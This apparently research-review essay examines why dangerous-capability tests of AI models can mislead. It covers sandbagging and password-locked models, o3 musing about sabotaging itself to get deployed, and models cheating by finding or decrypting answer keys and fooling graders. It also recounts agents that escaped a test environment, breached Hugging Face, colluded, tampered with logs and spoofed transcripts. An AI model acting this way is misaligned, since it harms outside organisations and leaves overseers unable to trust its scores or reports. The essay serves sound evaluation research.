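The formula complicates the claim that successes are more informative than failures. Suppose one model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and another to 0.5%. In 520 prompts, the worse model should produce about five harmful answers and the better one two or three. If a test of one of these models finds a single harmful answer, that is evidence that the model tested is the better one, and finding none is stronger evidence. A success is decisive only if the question is whether the model can produce the output at all. In that case, one example that others can reproduce settles the question, unless the grader made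 a mistake.

How many bits an evaluator needs depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, it should approve release only when the odds of danger are at most 1 to 100. Getting there from even odds takes 915 clean prompts when comparing a harm rate of 1% with one of 0.5%, and 92,097 when comparing 0.01% with 0.005%. With the procedure that has rates of 0.9 and 0.1, three clean repetitions are enough.

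This calculation requires q1, which the evaluator can't estimate from the model under test. The evaluator needs a positive control for that, a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Medical laboratories similarly run a sample from an infected patient to check that their test can detect the infection. If an evaluator's procedure finds nothing in the reference model, finding nothing in a new model is no evidence of safety. According to Kaur, developers routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them. Estimating q0 is harder because it requires a model known to be acceptable. An evaluator who can only put an upper limit on q0 can use that limit, but the result will understate the evidence.

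### From harmful outputs to capabilities

Kaur wrote these formulas for the rate at which a model gives harmful outputs. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something, and a model that can do it has no single natural success rate. The formulas still apply if p stands for the chance that one attempt succeeds, with the task, scoring and elicitation held fixed. The attempts must also be independent, and the tasks must resemble those a real attacker or an escaped model would face. Most importantly, the elicitation must be about as good as that attacker or model would manage.

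Even when all of this holds, expensive tests allow few attempts, so luck can strongly affect the result. AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at its simulated company network. If a model failed all ten, the 95% upper bound on its success rate would be about 26%. A model with a 10% chance of taking over the network on each attempt would fail all ten attempts in 35% of such tests.

An attacker may also get more attempts than the evaluator. If a model succeeds at a task once in a thousand attempts, someone who runs it 3,000 times has a 95% chance of at least one success. A low success rate is therefore not very reassuring when attempts take little effort and the attacker can recognize a success, as in a search for software flaws. It is more reassuring when each attempt takes weeks of laboratory work or may set off an alarm.

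The requirement that the tasks resemble real ones is hard to check. Kaur compared AdvBench and a second public set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real questions from users of a chat service. On a measure of how similar two texts are, the test prompts scored about 0.18 against each other and less than 0.06 against the real questions. Most of those users were not attackers, though, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the tests resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with instead. Without evidence that the test tasks resemble real ones, we can't infer from a clean result any limit on what a model will do in use.

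### A model that behaves differently in use

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how wrong an evaluator can be when that link is missing. In a black-box evaluation, the evaluator sees only a model's outputs. Srivastava imagines two models. One is safe, and the other gives the same outputs except on certain "trigger" inputs, which are rare in the test but common in use. Such triggers can arise by accident. For example, a self-driving car tested almost entirely in dry weather might meet snow on nearly every trip in a snowy region.

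The main result concerns any method of estimating a model's risk in use from its test outputs. For at least one of the two models, the average error will be no smaller than a quarter of the extra risk that the triggers cause in use, multiplied by the chance that the test contained no trigger. In symbols,

average error ≥ (δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m.

Here m is the number of test inputs, ε is the largest share of them that could be triggers, and δ is the smallest share of triggers among inputs in use. L is the difference in average harm between trigger inputs and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

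The last factor is the earlier formula for a clean result, with triggers in place of harmful outputs. If no trigger appears during testing, the two models give identical outputs and the evaluator can only guess which one is being tested. Their true risks differ by at least δL, so an estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint is off by at least δL/2. A blind guess is on the wrong side half the time, which gives the factor of 1/4.

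For a model that recognizes tests, the trigger could be any input that doesn't look like a test. Suppose such a model causes the maximum harm whenever it doesn't recognize an input as a test, and it fails to recognize only one test input in a million. After 10,000 test inputs, the guaranteed error is still about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This is a worst case. Srivastava assumes that the evaluator draws test inputs independently from a fixed source, has no data from real use, and faces an unsafe model that imitates the safe one perfectly on everything but triggers. Srivastava acknowledges that the result doesn't show that typical trained models are like this. An imperfect imitation would leave clues. The main result also doesn't cover an evaluator who chooses each input based on earlier answers. Srivastava proves a separate bound for that case, but it has ε where the main result has δ,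 so the guaranteed error is tiny when triggers are rare in tests. The main result is a reason not to trust the score from a fixed set of prompts, but it is much less informative about skilled testers who follow up on what they see.

An evaluator with access to a model's internals can train a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity and is meant to detect the state that goes with a trigger. The main concern is then how often the probe is right. Srivastava calculates how many samples this would take, but some of them must come from real use, and evaluators normally have no such samples before release. The posted proof also still contains abandoned calculations, so the exact number isn't reliable, though the main result doesn't depend on it.

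### Weak elicitation

A test can also have a low q1 because the evaluator hasn't found the right way to use the model. Barnett and Thiergart describe a case from 2024. On CyberSecEval 2, a hacking benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. In Project Naptime, Google's security researchers then gave the same model better tools and a better working procedure. It exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt, and all of them when allowed several attempts.

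In hindsight, GPT-4 Turbo can serve as a positive control, since it clearly had the ability. An evaluator might start out 50% confident that a similar model has the ability, test it on one of those flaws picked at random, and assume that a model without the ability would always fail. If the model failed under the original set-up, the evaluator's confidence should drop to 49%. If it failed under Project Naptime's set-up, that confidence should drop to about 22%.

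The example is old, and Barnett and Thiergart thought newer models might need less help because developers would train them to use tools and carry out long tasks, though they called this prediction very uncertain. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, which suggests that evaluators can still miss part of what a model can do, if only because they run out of token budget.

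Separate short tests would also miss what a model can learn during a task. A model that narrowly fails each part of a dangerous job might pick up what it lacks from documents or its own mistakes, and then succeed at the whole job.

Misuse is again the easier case, because evaluators only have to get more out of a model than attackers could. They also have some advantages over attackers, since a developer can give them a version of the model without safety training or train it specifically for the dangerous task. Evaluators lose these advantages if the developer publishes the weights or somebody steals them. Barnett and Thiergart see no comparable standard for a model acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no human had managed to bring out.

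Their claim that tests can't establish upper bounds is too strong if it means that a failure is never good evidence that a model lacks the capability. By Kaur's formula, a failure is very good evidence if the procedure nearly always works on capable models. But the evaluator measures q1 on the reference model and must assume it is about the same for the model under test. That is plausible if the two models are similar and both are trying. It is much less plausible if the tested model is new and more capable than any reference, or if it isn't trying.

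### Models that recognize tests and hold back

Evaluation awareness and sandbagging can also keep q1 low. Bengio and colleagues give two examples of evaluation awareness from the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. In one test, o3 answered questions about dangerous capabilities after reading that a high score might lead its developer to remove the knowledge. It wrote about whether it should "purposely sabotage ourselves to get deployed". In the other, o3 was given a list of unrealistic tasks. It wrote that the tasks made no sense and might be a test of whether it would mark them as complete without doing them.

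Written reasoning like this shows that a model can have the thought, but not how often it does or whether the thought changes its answers. In other experiments that Bengio and colleagues cite, some models scored lower than usual on capability tests when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. The researchers set up these situations deliberately, so the results don't show how common sandbagging is in ordinary evaluations. Attempts to train such behavior away have reduced it but not eliminated it, and penalizing it can teach a model to hide it instead.

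A model may also underperform without any strategy of its own. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, list several ways this could happen. A developer might try to remove dangerous knowledge but only suppress it. Training a model not to refuse requests might teach it to give poor answers instead of openly refusing. A dishonest developer could train a model to fail dangerous-capability tests.

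In all these cases, the positive control gives a misleadingly high q1 because the reference model does its best. The evaluator will then give too much weight to a clean result from a model that holds back. Running the test again won't fix this, because the runs aren't independent if the model holds back every time. Suppose that 30% of dangerous models would hold back on every run, that each run catches the rest 90% of the time, and that the test never gives a false alarm. After one clean run, an evaluator who began with even odds would put the chance that the model is dangerous at 27%. After a thousand clean runs, the chance would still be 23%.

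### A game of finding the sandbaggers

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether evaluators could catch a model that was underperforming on purpose. They split into two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models, two of which were deliberately underperforming, and the blue team had to identify them. To make those two, the red team used password-locking, which trains a model to do badly unless a certain signal appears in its input. The red team could then supply the signal and prove that the model still had the ability.

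The red team also gave some of the models odd habits to mislead the blue team. It made both sandbaggers by training Meta's Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), to imitate a much weaker Llama model with 8 billion.

| Model | What the red team did | Suspicion without training access | Suspicion with training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar (sandbagger) | Trained it to imitate the weak model on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
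| Oak (sandbagger) | Trained it to imitate the weak model on hacking tasks, and to overuse double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab (honest) | Trained it to overuse double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple (honest) | Trained it to switch languages now and then | 91% | 49% |
| Yew (honest) | Padded the weak model with layers that do nothing, so that it looked larger | 95% | 95% |

The models took tests of reasoning, programming, science, hacking and tic-tac-toe. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read records of the tests, try different prompts, and use probes that looked for signs of deception inside the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the sandbaggers. The probes had pointed to sandbagging in one of the sandbaggers,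 but the odd habits also triggered them, and the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct solutions from a stronger model. Cedar improved sharply after training on a single solution, which revealed that it was sandbagging. The blue team also cleared Maple. But it ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking tasks, and its suspicion of Oak fell below the level that counted as a detection. The final score was two correct out of five. Taylor and colleagues found afterwards that training on one correct solution to a task from the same test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. Training on a different test didn't reliably work, because Oak held back only on hacking.

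Training worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it, since some honest models also improved. In Kaur's terms, improvement after training is a signal with a high q0. But an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to know whether it was holding back, because training the model before testing it raises q1 either way. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that detection still matters, because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways.

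A password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that decides on its own to underperform. A model that reasons about when to fail might reveal this in its written reasoning, or it might resist the training. The tests all had clear right answers, but a perfect solution to a long, open-ended task can be hard to write. With ten models, five of them from an easier practice game, and a single blue team, Taylor and colleagues could not estimate how often evaluators would succeed in general.

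A year earlier, Barnett and Thiergart had pointed out that evaluators can train a model on known software flaws but have no solutions to show it for attacks that no human has thought of. Training also requires the developer's permission, which outside testers don't always get. The AI Security Institute found that the methods available to testers without deeper access were largely ineffective.

### Whether an unpublished test helps

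Keeping a test secret stops a model from learning the answers in advance, but it does little to raise a low q1 because it doesn't improve weak elicitation. It may even make weak elicitation harder to notice. Project Naptime could show how much the original testers had missed because its team was able to run the same benchmark.

Secrecy also doesn't stop a model from recognizing a test. When o3 suspected that it was being tested, it was because the tasks made no sense, and an unpublished task can be just as artificial as a published one. The sandbaggers in the auditing game are stronger evidence. The red team never trained them on items from the tests that the blue team used. It trained Cedar to underperform using school mathematics problems and ordinary chat, and Oak using made-up prompts that resembled hacking challenges. Both then underperformed on tests that were new to them. Oak held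 back when the instructions for using tools had the usual four-space indentation and did its best when the indentation was two spaces. Hiding the hacking tasks would not have changed Oak's behavior, but changing the layout would have.

To keep a model from recognizing a test, an evaluator therefore has to make it look like ordinary use, even if the test is unpublished. Bengio and colleagues say research into why models recognize tests, and whether developers can prevent it, is still in its early stages.

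The case for hiding the methods that evaluators use to catch sandbagging is stronger. In the auditing game, the red team could train its models against methods that rely on outputs alone, and those methods mostly failed. It could not train against the probes, because Taylor and colleagues wanted to represent an evaluator who had kept the probes out of training. The probes did better, even though the odd habits interfered with them. No version of the game let the red team train against both, so the results can't show how much of the difference was due to secrecy. But earlier research had found that developers can train a model to evade probes, which they can only do deliberately if they know roughly what the probes look for.

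## How a test loses its value once it can be read

The simplest argument for keeping a test secret is that anyone who reads it in advance can score well without having the ability it measures. Schools lock up exam papers for this reason. When an AI model is being tested, the reader may be the developer or the model itself.

Most research on this problem concerns ordinary benchmarks, where developers want high scores. A high score on a dangerous-capability test is bad news for the developer, so a leak can have different consequences.

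### Test questions in the training data

Developers train language models on text from much of the public internet, which may include any test posted online. To measure how much seeing a test in training helps a model, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with copies of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. They trained a separate model for each combination of model size, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, and number of copies, from 0 to 3,162.

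Up to 10 copies made little difference to the scores, but around 100 copies raised them to nearly 100%. Schaeffer and colleagues then changed either the wording of the problems or the numbers, but not both. Even heavily contaminated models solved almost none of the problems in either version. They had memorized the solutions without learning any mathematics that they could use elsewhere.

The memorized solutions were also easily disrupted by randomness. A language model usually picks each next word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much randomness is used. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. The effect was larger for long solutions, because each additional word is another chance to stray from the memorized text.

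This is only partly reassuring for dangerous-capability tests. A model can't complete a 32-step attack from memory alone when the network reacts to what it does. But the answer to a capture-the-flag task is a short string, which is easier to memorize than a long solution. A model that remembers which flaw a task contains also skips much of the work.

These models were far too small to solve the problems without having seen them, so nearly all their success came from memory. A large model can draw on both memory and real ability, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't show how the two combine. The threshold of 100 copies may not apply to large models either. For their largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text, a much larger share than any one test is likely to have in a leading model's data. However, larger models gained more from the same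 number of copies.

Even one copy had an effect that the scores did not show. If the trend from the team's clean models holds, it made almost every model better at predicting the text of the solutions than any amount of clean training would have. Researchers can look for traces like this in a finished model without seeing its training data.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, tested whether 31 openly available models had been trained on benchmark problems. They had ChatGPT reword the problems in two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K, and checked whether each model predicted the original wording better than the new one. Both benchmarks have a training set, which developers may train models on, and a test set, which they should not. About half the models showed signs of having been trained on the training sets. One small model,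 Qwen-1.8B, also correctly continued the text of 25 problems from the MATH test set at every point where the team checked.

This method can't always distinguish a model trained on both sets equally often from one trained on neither, and developers of closed models usually don't release the probabilities that the more sensitive measurements need. Developers can search their own training data instead, but that isn't reliable either. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) cites an experiment in which the method Meta used for its Llama 2 model, a search for overlapping strings of words, failed to detect items that researchers had planted.

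A common precaution is a canary string, a long random sequence of characters that a test's author puts in every file. Developers can search their training data for the string and leave out any file that contains it. If a finished model can complete the string from its first few characters, its developer probably trained on the test. But the precaution depends on developers filtering for the string, and people who quote a question in a paper or discuss it on a forum usually don't include the string.

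Developers admit that some contamination gets through. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 calls decontamination "not an exact science". The model scored 99.79% on a 2025 high school mathematics competition, and Anthropic was concerned that contamination had inflated the score.

### Training for tasks the developer has read about

A developer can also prepare a model for a test without having the exact items. METR's tests are a good example because METR has disclosed what is public. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Many of the tasks behind its 2025 estimates come from a collection called HCAST.

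METR gives each HCAST task a privacy label. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025) explains the labels, and Thomas Kwa, who worked on METR's paper, replied with the number of tasks that have each label.

| Label | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fully private | Only METR has seen and used the task | 32 |
| Public problem | The task is online, but the solution is not | 22 |
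| Public solution | The task and the solution are both online | 17 |
| Easy to memorize | The solution is online and looks particularly easy for a model to memorize | 18 |

Two more tasks were semi-private. The solutions to 35 of the 91 tasks, or slightly more than a third, were therefore public.

The true number may be higher, because the labels reflect only what METR knows. abstractapplic, who wrote one of the fully private tasks, points out that METR would have struggled to find out if its author had reused the ideas elsewhere. Leaks could also exaggerate progress over time, since newer models have had more opportunity than older ones to train on the same tasks.

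To check this, abstractapplic recalculated METR's trend using only the fully private tasks. At first, this moved the projected date for models to manage month-long tasks from before 2030 to mid-2039. METR's staff replied that the calculation had removed all the shortest tasks, which METR had written itself and never published. Without them, the oldest models have no measurable time horizon. When they were restored, the date was mid-2030, about half a year later than with all the tasks. When the trend included only models since GPT-4o, the delay was about two years.

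Kwa defended METR's use of public tasks on grounds of cost and statistics. METR had already spent over $150,000 to time people completing tasks, and it had no time to write 170 good private ones. Using 32 tasks instead of the paper's 170 makes the error bars about 2.3 times as wide. All the fully private HCAST tasks are also too hard for models before GPT-4, so using them alone shortens the period covered and widens the error bars on the trend by another factor of three. The recalculation gives no sign that leaked solutions greatly distort the trend, but with so few private tasks it could easily have missed a moderate distortion.

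An online post, *How to game the METR plot*, argues that developers could prepare a model even for tasks that METR keeps private. METR published a description of every HCAST task, so a developer could buy or generate practice material on the same subjects. In 2025 the best models had time horizons of one to four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks in that range, mostly hacking contests and machine-learning work. With so few tasks, one or two extra successes would lengthen a model's time horizon considerably.

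*How to game the METR plot* does not accuse developers of training models in hacking and machine learning to impress METR, since they have other reasons to do so. In a reply, a co-author of the METR paper disputed some of the post's claims but agreed that one of the main reasons people read too much into time horizons is that the tasks are few and narrow in range.

How much targeted training distorts a test for dangerous capabilities depends on what the evaluator concludes from the result. A model that wins hacking contests after practicing them has become better at hacking contests, and an evaluator is right to raise an alarm about that skill. But the evaluator would be mistaken to treat the contests as representative of everything an attacker does, or of long tasks in general.

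### Answers found during the test

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, distinguishes contaminated training data from "solution contamination", in which an agent finds the answer while taking the test. This can happen even if the test was written after the model's training ended. In 2025, CAISI searched its own test records for examples. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks from past competitions, it found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a task by finding an answer or walkthrough online, and one in which o3 had. It also discovered that agents had found a flag, the string that serves as a task's answer, accidentally left in a configuration file, so agents can find answers even when nobody has published them.

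CAISI found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, but attempts were much more common. Scale AI, a company that also evaluates models, measured a larger effect. CAISI reports that Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers on the web, and that their performance fell by about 15% when the company blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks.

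BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that test whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that when several agents worked together on the test, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 11 answers in ways the test's designers had not intended. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, the model had identified the benchmark in two cases and decrypted the answer key.

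In one case, the model used about 30 million tokens and ran hundreds of failed searches before it suspected that the question was from a test because it was so oddly specific. It went through a list of known benchmarks until it identified BrowseComp, and then found the encrypted answers. In another 16 cases, it tried the same approach but failed for technical reasons. The Decoder reports that Anthropic did not treat this as a security problem, because it had set no limits on how the model could search.

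BrowseComp's answers were encrypted, but the key was in public code. Encryption like this can keep answers out of training data, because programs that collect web text don't usually decrypt what they find. It gives little protection against an agent that can read the code and write a program to decrypt the answers. A canary string doesn't stop such an agent either, since it only marks files for developers to leave out of training. A METR researcher mentions in a reply to abstractapplic that METR stores the solutions to RE-Bench, its set of AI research tasks, in compressed files to keep them out of training data. An agent with internet access could probably open those files too.

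The effect on the score was tiny. Anthropic blocked the leaked sources and repeated the 11 questions. Opus 4.6 got 8 of them right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had 11 unintended solutions. It got only 5 of them right the second time, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%, according to Anthropic.

A few leaked answers would matter much more in a small test. On the six longest of AISI's capped hacking tasks, for example, one leaked answer could change the result by 17 percentage points.

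Evaluators can forbid searching, but models don't always obey. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, examined hacking tasks with explicit limits on what a model could do. A run counted as cheating if the model broke the rules or went outside the task's scope to reach the goal. A second AI system read the record of each run and flagged possible cases. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates for five models, each with 475 runs, ranging from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

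These figures count attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked, and are probably too low because the monitoring system may have missed some. Common methods included searching the web for solutions, attacking computers that weren't part of the task, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. AISI also reviews the records by hand before it publishes capability results, and to the best of its knowledge no model has successfully cheated in any result it has reported.

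AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat. But CAISI cites an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made common benchmarks impossible to solve and found that more capable models generally cheated more. The two findings may be compatible, because cheating is the only way to pass an impossible test.

One of AISI's own tasks was impossible by mistake. A model working on it ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded if its systems had been less secure.

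AISI also asked models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious. The models did not consistently admit to cheating, and called it wrong less than half the time. Reading their written reasoning was no more reliable. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of the actions that counted as cheating.

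Hiding a test's tasks would stop a model from finding the answers online, but not from fooling the grader. CAISI uses a non-public version of CVE-Bench that includes some private tasks. The test measures whether a model can exploit known software flaws, and the grader checks whether the model produced a particular effect on the target computer. Several models found ways to produce the effect without exploiting the flaw, and the grader counted these as successes.

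### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their test environment. Willison recounts that they were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, whose paper appeared in May 2026. Its 898 problems come from real software flaws, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) explains that models must write working attacks for flaws that are already known.

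OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, both made less likely to refuse hacking requests. OpenAI (2026) later described the unreleased one as a research prototype that it never intended to release. The models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's systems and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 21 July, OpenAI confirmed that its own models were responsible.

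gmagazine quotes OpenAI's disclosure that the models "inferred" that Hugging Face might host solutions to ExploitGym, whose code is public on GitHub. They could guess this because ExploitGym is a public benchmark and Hugging Face is a well-known place to find such material. A model taking an unpublished test would have less basis for a similar guess.

In *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*, Jingxuan He, one of ExploitGym's creators, told Doan and Anderson that his team had expected models to look for shortcuts and built in a way to detect them. When models had cheated before, they had stayed inside the test environment and the files they were given. This time the agents also got into a customer's cloud platform account that contained material from CyberGym, an older benchmark by the same team. He said that this copy was open to anyone on the internet and that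 he did not know who had set it up. Once a benchmark is public, its creators can't control how well other people secure their copies.

OpenAI and METR give different accounts of what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI's disclosure describes a search for solutions, and Willison, like Doan and Anderson, reported that the agents were looking for the test's answers. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, then spent a total of six days at OpenAI and described their investigation in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded that the agents were trying to understand how ExploitGym's grader worked.

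The investigators' timeline supports METR's account. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had been using an unauthorized message board. Greenblatt (2026) reports that within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked for ExploitGym in general. They then spent days trying to get the grader to accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs. Agents that already had a general cheat would have needed the answers less than they needed to know what the grader checked. But about 700 agents took part in the attack, and they may not all have had the same aim.

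Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate only events between 7 and 13 July. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Agents may therefore be able to falsify the transcripts that evaluators read to check for cheating.

What an evaluator should hide depends partly on which account is right. If the agents wanted answers, the evaluator could store the answers where no agent can reach them, or use tasks that don't need a stored answer. If they wanted to understand the grader, hiding it may have given them a reason to look for it, but publishing it would make it easier to fool.

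### False alarms and hidden danger

When a leak helps a model pass, the score overstates what the model can do. On a dangerous-capability test, the result is a false alarm, and the developer may delay a release or add unnecessary safeguards. abstractapplic finds overestimates easier to accept than underestimates. In abstractapplic's view, the biases in METR's tests seem to make models look more capable than they are, so readers can treat the results as an upper bound, and people who claim that AI is safe should bear the burden of proof. That argument applies to leaks, but weak elicitation can still make a score too low.

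Inflated scores can also hide danger. If a model already in use had seen the test and a new model had not, equal scores would mean that the new model is more capable. A developer who argued that the new model is safe to release because it scores no higher would miss this difference. A developer may also dismiss a high score as contamination when the ability is real. OpenAI avoided this mistake with Astra by also testing it on newer flaws.

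Evaluators can make the opposite error when they correct for cheating. If they count every cheating run on a danger test as a failure, they will understate what the model can do. If Anthropic had marked all 11 of Opus 4.6's unintended BrowseComp solutions as wrong, the score would have fallen to about 85.9%, although the model could solve 8 of those problems without cheating. Cheating can also lower a score without any correction. The Decoder reports that in four of the BrowseComp cases, the model focused so heavily on finding the benchmark that it never gave a usable answer.

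Some shortcuts should count as evidence of dangerous capability. CAISI treats a found answer as contamination when the model would not have that information in the real situation the test is meant to imitate. A criminal attacking a known flaw can also search the web, so a model that finds and adapts a published attack may be showing the help a criminal would get from it. Looking up the flag for a practice task is not evidence of that help. The agents' breach of Hugging Face invalidated any score they got by cheating, but it was strong evidence that they could break into a real company's systems.

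The most dangerous use of a leaked test is to train a model to refuse its questions or answer them badly, which is a form of sandbagging. A developer could also do this without intending to cheat, if its safety team collects published questions as examples of what a model should refuse.

A developer needs much less information to lower a score in this way than to raise it. Xu and colleagues distinguish between leaks of questions alone and leaks that include the answers. A model needs the answers to memorize its way to a high score, but a developer can train it to refuse using only the questions. An evaluator who publishes the questions and hides the answer key therefore gets some protection against false alarms, but almost none against false certification. Even the questions may be unnecessary, since the red team in the auditing game made Oak fail hacking tests without training it on any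 of the tests' items.

Contamination checks are mostly designed to detect signs that a model has memorized a test. Comparing a model's scores on original and reworded questions could in principle reveal both kinds of distortion. A model that has memorized the answers should do worse on the new wording, as in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, while one trained to refuse particular questions should do better. But if the trained failure extends to every question on the subject, as it did with Oak, the model will fail both versions and the comparison won't reveal the distortion.

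## What harmful information a test can carry

Evaluators also have a reason to keep a test secret even if no model ever trains on it, because people who want to cause the kind of harm it covers may learn something useful from reading it.

Someone planning harm could learn from a published test in four ways. The questions and answers may contain dangerous facts. The threat model may serve as a list of promising routes to the harm. The description of the elicitation method may show how to get more out of a model, and the results may show which model to use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, guidance from an industry group of AI developers, recommends limits on publishing all four when the subject is biology. Each needs its own precautions, since deleting dangerous questions from a test doesn't prevent the misuse of a published elicitation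 method.

### Screening questions for publication

In 2024, developers kept many of their weapons-related tests private. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued in *The WMDP Benchmark* that this held back research on reducing the danger, and released a public test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). It had 4,157 multiple-choice questions (the number differs between versions): 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on hacking and 412 on chemistry. The test cost more than $200,000 to develop.

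The test is a "proxy" because the team avoided asking directly about the most dangerous knowledge. The questions cover prerequisites for that knowledge, closely related topics, or single components of it. The team expected a model that lacked this knowledge to lack the dangerous knowledge as well.

Subject experts flagged any question they considered sensitive, and the team dropped it immediately. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked every question in those subjects. Outside lawyers helped the team assess whether publication would comply with US export controls. The team had also chosen its topics with publication in mind, leaving out some areas of biology. It thought an unskilled person could find much of the rest through routine online searches.

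The screening removed 122 biology questions, which the team kept as a private test. The team then compared two openly available models on the public and private questions, before and after unlearning, a training method for removing hazardous knowledge. Each model's accuracy was similar on both sets. If this holds more generally, an evaluator can withhold the most dangerous questions and still get nearly the same measurement from the others. But both models were small by current standards, and all the questions were multiple-choice. The comparison doesn't show that a harmless proxy would work for testing a practical skill, such as finding out why an experiment failed.

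The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) comes closer to measuring that skill. It asks about laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong, and 172 of its 279 questions require images. Its creators share it only with selected parties. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test excludes explicitly hazardous material, so hiding dangerous recipes can't be the only reason for the restriction.

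There are two plausible reasons to restrict the test. Scientists learn much of their troubleshooting in the laboratory and often don't write it down, so an expert's answer to a troubleshooting question may add more to the open literature than a WMDP question based on a published paper. A public copy could also end up in models' training data, which would be a reason to restrict the test even if every question were harmless.

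Newer biology tests are restricted too. Only two of the 107 tasks in *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) are public, as examples, and the paper describes restricted access as accepted practice in biosecurity research.

### What a question adds to the open literature

The case for secrecy depends on what a malicious reader would learn from a test that they couldn't easily learn elsewhere. For WMDP, that is probably very little. Li and colleagues acknowledge that many of the biology questions came from open-access papers that were likely already in models' training data. A collection may still be more useful than its parts, because experts have selected the relevant facts and marked the correct answers.

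In the laboratory trial described earlier, AI didn't significantly help novices complete a multistage procedure, which is indirect evidence that facts alone don't get novices very far. A few hundred test questions would presumably help less than a model that can answer follow-up questions. However, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) point out in *BioTIER* that many participants in both groups failed to complete the procedure, which made an effect harder to detect, and that there were signs that AI helped with individual steps. A trained biologist who lacks only one piece of knowledge might also gain much more than a novice.

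Li and colleagues relied on experts' judgement to decide which questions were safe to publish. A better, more direct check would be to give some people the test and others only the internet, then compare what they could do. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind, and it would be hard to run one safely for the most sensitive questions.

### Why hacking tests are more open

Hacking exercises have a long history outside AI. *CTFusion* (2026), which tests AI agents in live capture-the-flag competitions, describes such competitions as controlled, legal settings for education and research. Many of the challenges and their solutions are public, and designers of AI tests have largely published theirs too.

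*Cybench* (2024) takes its tasks from past competitions, and both the benchmark and its code are public. Its ethics statement acknowledges that attackers could use them and that releasing them might speed up the development of better hacking agents. It defends the release by arguing that the risk was limited because agents could not yet complete difficult tasks. It adds that security staff could use the agent to look for weaknesses in their own systems, and that they needed to prepare for attackers who would use language models anyway.

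The argument for publishing tests because agents are weak is now out of date, since Claude Mythos Preview can take over a simulated company network. A team that published a test when models were weak can't take it back. The arguments about defenders don't depend on how capable models are.

The main difference from biology is that people can fix software. *CyberGym* (2025) uses only flaws that developers had patched at least three months before the benchmark included them. Its team also found new flaws, and withheld the inputs that trigger them until a patch was available or the standard 90-day disclosure period had passed. Once users install a patch, details of the flaw are of little use against them. A vaccine against a new virus takes much longer to develop and distribute than a patch, so dangerous biological information can stay dangerous for many years.

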